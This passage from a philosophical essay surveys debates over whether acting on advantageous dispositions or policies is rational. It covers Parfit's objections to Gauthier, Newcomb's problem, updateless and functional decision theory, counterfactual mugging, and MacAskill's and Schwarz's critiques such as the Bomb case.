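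In Parfit's example, Schelling's Case, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a while, so that threats become pointless. While drugged, he beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that these acts are rational because they convince the robber that threats will not work. Parfit then stipulates that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the acts achieve nothing. They still come from an advantageous disposition, so G still implies that they are rational.

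Gauthier was willing to say that the case shows that our ordinary ideas about rationality are mistaken. He also said that "rationality" is a technical term in this debate. Parfit replies that his own question was about what is rational in the ordinary sense, and that Gauthier cannot correct ordinary ideas by stipulating a new meaning. A defender of Gauthier might restrict the principle to dispositions that work through deliberation. This would exclude simple frenzy, but not a case in which the drug makes the man deliberate badly.

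### Can a useful theory be false?

Gauthier's original argument for G began from S. If S is true, it is rational to do whatever will be best for us. Changing our conception of rationality from S to G would be best for us, so it is rational to make the change. Gauthier concluded that G is the correct theory.

In a letter to Parfit, the philosopher Shelly Kagan pointed out that the argument fails whether or not S is true. S and G are incompatible, so if S is true, G is false. If S is false, G might be true, but the fact that S would make it rational to believe G doesn't support G.

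Gauthier later dropped S as a premise and argued directly that we would do better by accepting G. Parfit replies that this could show only that G is useful to believe. Gauthier himself imagined a demon who rewards false beliefs about rationality. In Parfit's example, the demon might reward the belief that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie. Gauthier agreed that the rewards would not make such beliefs true.

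Newcomb's predictor is a little like this demon. Believing that one-boxing is rational may be worth a million dollars to someone who would not one-box otherwise, but that is not evidence that the belief is true. Kagan's objection therefore defeats any argument that starts from CDT, shows that a follower of CDT would want to believe that one-boxing is rational, and concludes that it is.

It does not refute someone who makes success the standard from the start. Greene, who counts Gauthier among the "success-first" theorists, compares decision theory to an experiment. If the experiment varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, two-boxing does better by $1,000. If it varies the decision theory that people use and lets the predictor respond, theories that recommend one-boxing do far better. This is close to Kavka's contrast between acts and dispositions, and it leaves open which experiment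 we should use to decide how to choose. *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* tries to settle that by considering what we use the notion of rationality for. It finds problems in Gauthier's version and develops another. It argues that intuitions about cases do not decide between this new version and CDT, but that the new version better serves the purposes for which we ordinarily need the notion of rationality.

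### Gauthier's narrower theory

By 1994, Gauthier no longer held that every act that comes from a useful intention is rational. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, restates his new rule. Under this rule, it is rational to form an intention if one expects that carrying it out will leave one better off than never having formed it, and rational to carry it out if one still expects this when the time comes.

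The farmer who has received help passes the test, since returning the help leaves him better off than if he had harvested alone. So does someone who drinks Kavka's toxin after winning the million. A nation that has suffered a nuclear attack fails the test, because retaliating would leave it worse off than if it had never made the threat. Gauthier acknowledged that his earlier defence of deterrence was mistaken if the new account was right.

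The difference is that a farmer has to keep his word, at a loss to himself, only after it has brought him the help he wanted, whereas a threatener has to retaliate, also at a loss, only after the threat has failed.

The new rule also excludes some promises that would benefit the person making them on average. In one of Gauthier's examples, mutual help is worth 8 to the first farmer with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2. Its expected value is 6.4, compared with 5 for going without help. His neighbour will help only if he promises unconditionally, because refusing is worth 9 to her, while helping has an expected value of 8 if he returns the help only when he is lucky. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise would leave him worse off than never having made it. Under the rule, he could not rationally keep it in that case, so he cannot sincerely make it.

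Gauthier partly makes up for this by allowing for standing plans that cover many occasions. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutters may lose by retaliating this time and still be better off than if it had never adopted the plan. He excludes "apocalyptic" threats, which bring utter disaster on the threatener if they fail, because the disaster would outweigh everything gained from the plan.

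Parfit's article does not discuss this theory, but his revised island story remains a problem for it. The threat-ignorer would have died earlier without his disposition, so refusing the coconut leaves him better off than if he had never acquired the disposition. Gauthier's comparison therefore still seems to favour refusing while the rescue party is on the beach.

### From promises and threats to the boxes

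Gauthier discusses Newcomb's problem in "In the Neighbourhood of the Newcomb-Predictor" (1989), where, according to *Preference's Progress*, he explicitly defends the idea that it is rational to act on rationally chosen dispositions. The implications for which boxes to take depend on how this principle is formulated. The table is a reconstruction that applies Parfit's three formulations to someone who made herself a one-boxer before the prediction, with an unqualified disposition to leave the thousand, and shows whether each supports acting on that disposition.

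| | Opaque box closed | Million visible | Box visibly empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) It was reasonable to acquire the disposition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (B) Acquiring it has turned out well, as far as she can tell | Yes | Yes | No |
| (C) Having it is good for her now | No | No | No |

Only (A) supports walking away with nothing when the predictor has made a mistake and she can see that the box is empty. The Bomb case, which critics have used against functional decision theory, has the same structure, except that acting on the disposition means death. (C) never supports one-boxing, because the disposition can no longer benefit her after the prediction. This is a problem for a one-boxer who relies on Gauthier, because (C) is the version that best handles the island.

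The 1994 theory agrees with (B) if she formed an intention to one-box before the prediction. One-boxing is then like keeping an assurance, because she gives up the thousand after her intention has probably brought her the million. But in many versions of the problem, the chooser first hears about the boxes after the predictor has acted. She has made no earlier commitment, so the 1994 theory gives her no reason to leave the thousand. Gauthier's earlier view could still support one-boxing if she had the right disposition all along.

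The main arguments against Gauthier also apply to Newcomb's problem. Lewis judges the disposition and the act separately, which requires only that a disposition can have good effects of its own before anyone acts on it. The predictor's response is such an effect. Even if the predictor is accurate, we can still ask whether the chooser acts rationally. Gauthier might have said that someone who cannot overcome a disposition cannot be irrational for acting on it. Parfit replies that a person could have acted otherwise, in the relevant sense, if nothing but her own desires or dispositions stopped her. If that sort of inability were an excuse and determinism were true, every act would count as rational.

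Other parts of the debate depend on details of the examples. Gauthier's view seems most plausible when a farmer has accepted her neighbour's help and owes him something in return, but a one-boxer has promised the predictor nothing. Kavka's and Lewis's view is persuasive partly because retaliation is horrific and anyone who retaliates already knows that the threat has failed. A one-boxer harms nobody, gives up at most $1,000, and usually gets $1 million.

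## Do theories that choose policies remove the conflict?

Under updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses the policy, or the output of her decision function, that would have the best results, and acts on it. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each situation she might observe. On both theories, taking one box is the rational act, even after the prediction has been made. This removes the conflict only for people who accept this way of judging acts. Critics reject it because the best policy sometimes requires an act that the agent knows will ruin her.

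### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has access to its own source code, receives all the AI's memories and sensory data as input, and must choose an output. Any program that runs the same code, or logically equivalent code, on the same input will produce the same output. If a predictor works by running an accurate model of the algorithm, the choice of output determines both what the AI does and what the predictor predicts.

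Dai treats the world as a program, or a range of possible programs, in which the agent's algorithm may appear in several places. For each output it could give, the algorithm estimates how these programs would run, then picks the output with the highest expected utility. It does not first use the input to update the probabilities of the programs. A UDT agent therefore still gives weight to possibilities that her observations have ruled out, as long as her choice affects what happens in them.

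In this first version, the algorithm chose an output only for the input it had received. Dai revised the theory in 2010 so that it chooses a whole policy. Suppose two copies of an agent, labelled 1 and 2, win a prize only if they press different buttons. Neither copy has a reason to prefer one button, but the policy "press left if you are 1 and right if you are 2" wins. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of a policy f as

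EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The sum runs over possible histories E. M(f, E) is the probability the agent gives to E, supposing she follows f, and U(E) is the utility of E. The agent finds the policy with the highest EU before considering any input, then does what that policy assigns to the input she gets.

The theory's most striking recommendation concerns counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, he gives you $10,000 if he predicts that you would have paid him $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and he explains all this and asks for the $100. If he never errs, the value of a policy of paying, before the toss, is

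0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

A policy of refusing is worth nothing if the predictor is always right, but he does not have to be very good for paying to be the better policy. If he is right with probability p, whatever your policy, paying is worth 5,000p − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − p), so paying is better when p is above 0.505.

Once the coin has landed tails, CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money, while UDT recommends paying. *Another attempt to explain UDT* argues that your decision logically affects both the heads case and the tails case, which have equal weight, and that learning you are in the tails case does not change this. Paying is harder to accept than one-boxing, because a one-boxer usually leaves with a million dollars, while someone who pays the mugger knows that she will get nothing for it. She could refuse even under Gauthier's 1994 theory, because paying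 leaves her $100 worse off than if she had never had the policy.

### Functional decision theory

Two working calculators will both give 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of such systems "subjunctively depends" on the function they both compute. They think an accurate predictor's behaviour depends in this way on the chooser's decision function, because the predictor has a model of that function.

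Their formula for FDT closely resembles one for CDT. Let P be the agent's probabilities, G a graph of what depends on what, x her observations and V the value of the outcome. The operation "do", from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal models, sets a variable to some value and recalculates whatever depends on it, leaving everything else alone. The two theories choose the act a that maximizes:

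- CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

CDT compares options by varying the physical act, while FDT varies the output of the decision function. CDT also conditions on what the agent has observed, whereas FDT uses the observation only to determine which output to vary.

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The chooser draws a graph in which both her act and the prediction depend on her decision function, and the contents of the opaque box depend on the prediction.
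2. She sets the function's output to one-boxing. The million is then there with probability 0.99, and the expected value is $990,000.
3. She sets the output to two-boxing. The probability of the million falls to 0.01, and the expected value is $11,000.
4. One-boxing has the higher value, so she takes one box.

EDT gives the same figures, but FDT ignores correlations that do not run through the decision function. In the smoking lesion case, the lesion does not depend on the function's output, so FDT recommends smoking.

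Once the chooser has concluded that she should take only one box, she is 99% sure that it contains the million. Couldn't she now take both boxes? Yudkowsky and Soares answer that to imagine doing so, she has to imagine her decision function giving a different output, and in that case the predictor would probably have left that box empty.

She reasons the same way when she can see the million. Suppose the predictor fills the box if he expects her to leave the thousand on seeing both boxes full, and let q be the probability that she takes both boxes if the million is missing. One-boxing when she sees the million is then worth $990,000 + $10q, and two-boxing is worth $10,010 + $990q. If q is 1, these values are $990,010 and $11,000. Two-boxing is worth so little because an agent who would take both boxes on seeing the million would rarely see it.

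Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies, like the revised UDT, but they use the simpler version because, as far as they can tell, the two differ only in some problems involving several agents.

### From the best policy to the rational act

Kavka credits one-boxers only with a rational disposition, whereas UDT and FDT are meant to determine which act is rational now. Unlike Gauthier's 1994 theory, they don't require an earlier intention. Someone who first hears of the boxes after the prediction can still work out the best policy and follow it.

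Yudkowsky and Soares argue partly from precommitment. Followers of CDT agree that it is rational to bind oneself to one-boxing before the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares think it should then also be rational to act predictably as though one had bound oneself. Anyone who accepts Kavka's diagnosis will reject this step, because only the binding affects what is in the box.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne hold that doing badly only when you can't bind yourself in advance does not count against the decision rule you follow. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) discusses this view and suggests rejecting it. The view would help two-boxers, who miss the million only because nobody bound them to one-boxing in time.

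FDT also suggests a new reply to Chappell's point that Rachel, the two-boxer, envies Irene's disposition rather than her choice. A defender of FDT can say that by wanting to have Irene's disposition and still take both boxes, Rachel is wishing for one function to give two different answers to the same question, one in the predictor's model and one at the boxes. But this reply assumes that we should assess the outputs of functions rather than particular acts, which Chappell denies.

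In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Chappell also imagines a demon who tortures anyone whose rational capacities exceed some minimum, so people are better off being less rational. Yudkowsky and Soares set such cases aside as unfair. They claim FDT does best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand and not on how she decides. Newcomb's predictor is fair by this standard, because he rewards anyone who predictably takes one box. They admit they have no precise definition of fairness. If someone punishes everybody who acts as an FDT agent would, the punishment depends only on behaviour, but it still seems unfair to FDT.

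Kavka's diagnosis leaves out followers of EDT. Greene includes them by adding a third experiment to the one that varies acts and the one that varies decision theories. This third experiment records how much people who perform each act win on average, without holding the prediction fixed. Greene also doesn't concede that two-boxers are right about which act is rational. They are right about the effects of acts, but Greene thinks that in a theory of rational decision we can instead study the effects of using a decision theory, much as a pharmacist tests a medicine by its results.

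Greene finds support for this in the economist Thomas Schelling's work. Two people in separate rooms win a prize if they name the same side of a coin. Under standard game theory, they should pick at random, which succeeds half the time, but a large majority say "heads" and so do better. Schelling concluded that the best available rule is rational, however people justify it. The example is a good reason to look at results, but it supports one-boxing less strongly, because someone who expects her partner to say "heads" also does best by saying it herself. The successful rule therefore never requires an act that is worse for her.

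### One-boxing within causal decision theory

Spohn defends one-boxing without giving up CDT. In the usual causal diagram of Newcomb's problem, the act and the prediction both affect the money, and neither affects the other. Spohn adds the decision to the diagram, meaning the whole state of beliefs, desires and intentions that leads to the act. If this state causes both the act and the prediction, then deciding to take one box causes the predictor to fill it, and CDT recommends deciding that way. Spohn compares this to a version of the smoking case in which the desire to smoke causes cancer by a route that doesn't involve smoking. Someone who knew this would have reason not to have the desire, and so not to smoke.

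But a chooser who first hears about the boxes after the prediction seems to decide too late. Spohn replies that the chooser may have been committed to one-boxing all along and only discovers this when she deliberates, just as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it. Spohn concedes that this may be the weak part of the account.

Two-boxers would still deny that it is rational to carry out the early decision. Spohn counts people as decided only if they refuse to reconsider, so for them that question does not arise at the boxes. But a two-boxer can still ask whether it is rational to keep refusing to reconsider when the money is already in place.

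Causal reasoning can also favour taking one box if the predictor simulates the chooser in such detail that she can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she is, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in the real box. This gives her a causal reason to take one box if she cares what the real chooser wins. The argument doesn't apply to predictors who use other methods.

### The Bomb case

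Very few academic decision theorists accept FDT, according to the critical essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. One reason is what FDT recommends when the chooser knows the predictor has made a mistake.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept one such case themselves. A blackmailer threatens to release information that would cost her victim $1,000,000 unless he pays $1,000, and she threatens only people she expects to pay. If she mistakenly threatens a refuser 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, while paying costs $1,000. Under FDT, the victim should therefore refuse even after he has received the threat, as in Parfit's story of the fatal threat. If her error rate were above 0.1%, he should pay.

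William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case with higher stakes. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a bomb, and if you take that box you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor left a note explaining that she put the bomb in Left because she predicted you would take Right. If she had predicted you would take Left, she would have put nothing in it. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. You are the last person in the universe, and no predictor will ever respond to your choices again.

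Let D be the amount of money that would be as bad to lose as your life. Before the prediction, the expected costs of the two policies are:

- Take Left: D divided by a trillion trillion
- Take Right: about $100

Left is the better policy unless D is more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes a version in which you can't do better by planning to take Left unless you see a bomb there, because the predictor forecasts what you would do on seeing the bomb. If you would then take Right, she puts a bomb in Left, and you pay the $100.

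At the moment of choice, you know that Left means death and Right means losing $100. MacAskill proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who is certain what each option will bring should choose the one with the highest utility. CDT and EDT recommend Right, but FDT recommends Left, which MacAskill finds much less plausible than even the worst recommendations of the other two theories.

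*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* tries to refute this criticism. Defenders of FDT accept that anyone who takes Left here will burn, but they point out that someone with that policy has almost no chance of ever facing this choice. They think judging the policy by this one case is as wrong as recommending a terrible lottery because one ticket wins. The comparison supports the policy of taking Left but doesn't answer the objection to the act, because people who decline a lottery ticket don't know that it will win, whereas the chooser can see the bomb. Others recommend Right, arguing that you are more likely to be misinformed about the predictor than to have met such a rare error. That would be sensible in real life, but MacAskill stipulates the error rate.

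The case therefore brings back the conflict that Kavka described, with a policy in place of a disposition. MacAskill complains that it is unclear whether FDT assesses acts, agents or decision procedures. He contrasts theories that judge acts directly with rule-consequentialism, which judges rules by their consequences and acts by whether they conform to the best rules. If FDT judges acts in this indirect way, its defenders need to explain why an agent should follow the best policy when she can see that doing so will kill her.

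Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* makes a similar objection with a smaller payment. He argues that you should pay a blackmailer a dollar if it will stop him from ruining you and you will never be in such a situation again. Under FDT, you would refuse, because the blackmailer would probably have left a refuser alone. Schwarz answers that it is too late for that: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

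Schwarz also questions whether followers of FDT do better. Among people who have already received a threat, followers of CDT do better, because they pay the dollar and avoid ruin. Followers of FDT do better only if we count the threats they never receive. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent should count them. But the engineer could also build a follower of CDT who is too proud to give in to blackmail, and blackmailers would leave that agent alone too. That agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks this situation practically never arises in a world like ours.

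### What depends on a decision function?

FDT recommends one-boxing only if the prediction depends on the chooser's decision function, and MacAskill argues that most predictions would not. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take two, and the predictor bases its predictions on nationality. It doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so FDT seems to treat the correlation like the one in the smoking lesion case and recommend two-boxing. FDT's defenders could accept this, but MacAskill thinks the theory would then lose much of its original appeal, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

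It can also be unclear whether two systems compute the same function. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The two calculators give different answers if the sign means the same thing in both countries, but they give the same answers in different notation if its meaning is reversed abroad. MacAskill thinks nothing in the machines themselves settles which description is right, and that nothing in a chooser and a predictor themselves settles whether they compute the same function.

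A case from Schwarz shows that FDT can also take too much into account. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than never have existed. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, and he ends up worse off than a follower of CDT. FDT differs here from the view that one should act on the disposition that is beneficial to have, because the man's own disposition had no influence on his father.

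Supposing that the function gives a different output also raises a logical difficulty. If a function gives one-boxing for some input, it is mathematically impossible for it to give two-boxing for the same input. Schwarz points out that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so by the usual way of reasoning from such suppositions, the box would be both empty and full. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of these suppositions but regard the problem as technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false.

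Schwarz asks why FDT's defenders don't have the agent suppose something possible instead, namely that she is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice. This would avoid the impossible supposition, but it would bring FDT very close to evaluating dispositions. Its defenders would then have to show, as Gauthier tried to, that having a good disposition makes acting on it rational.
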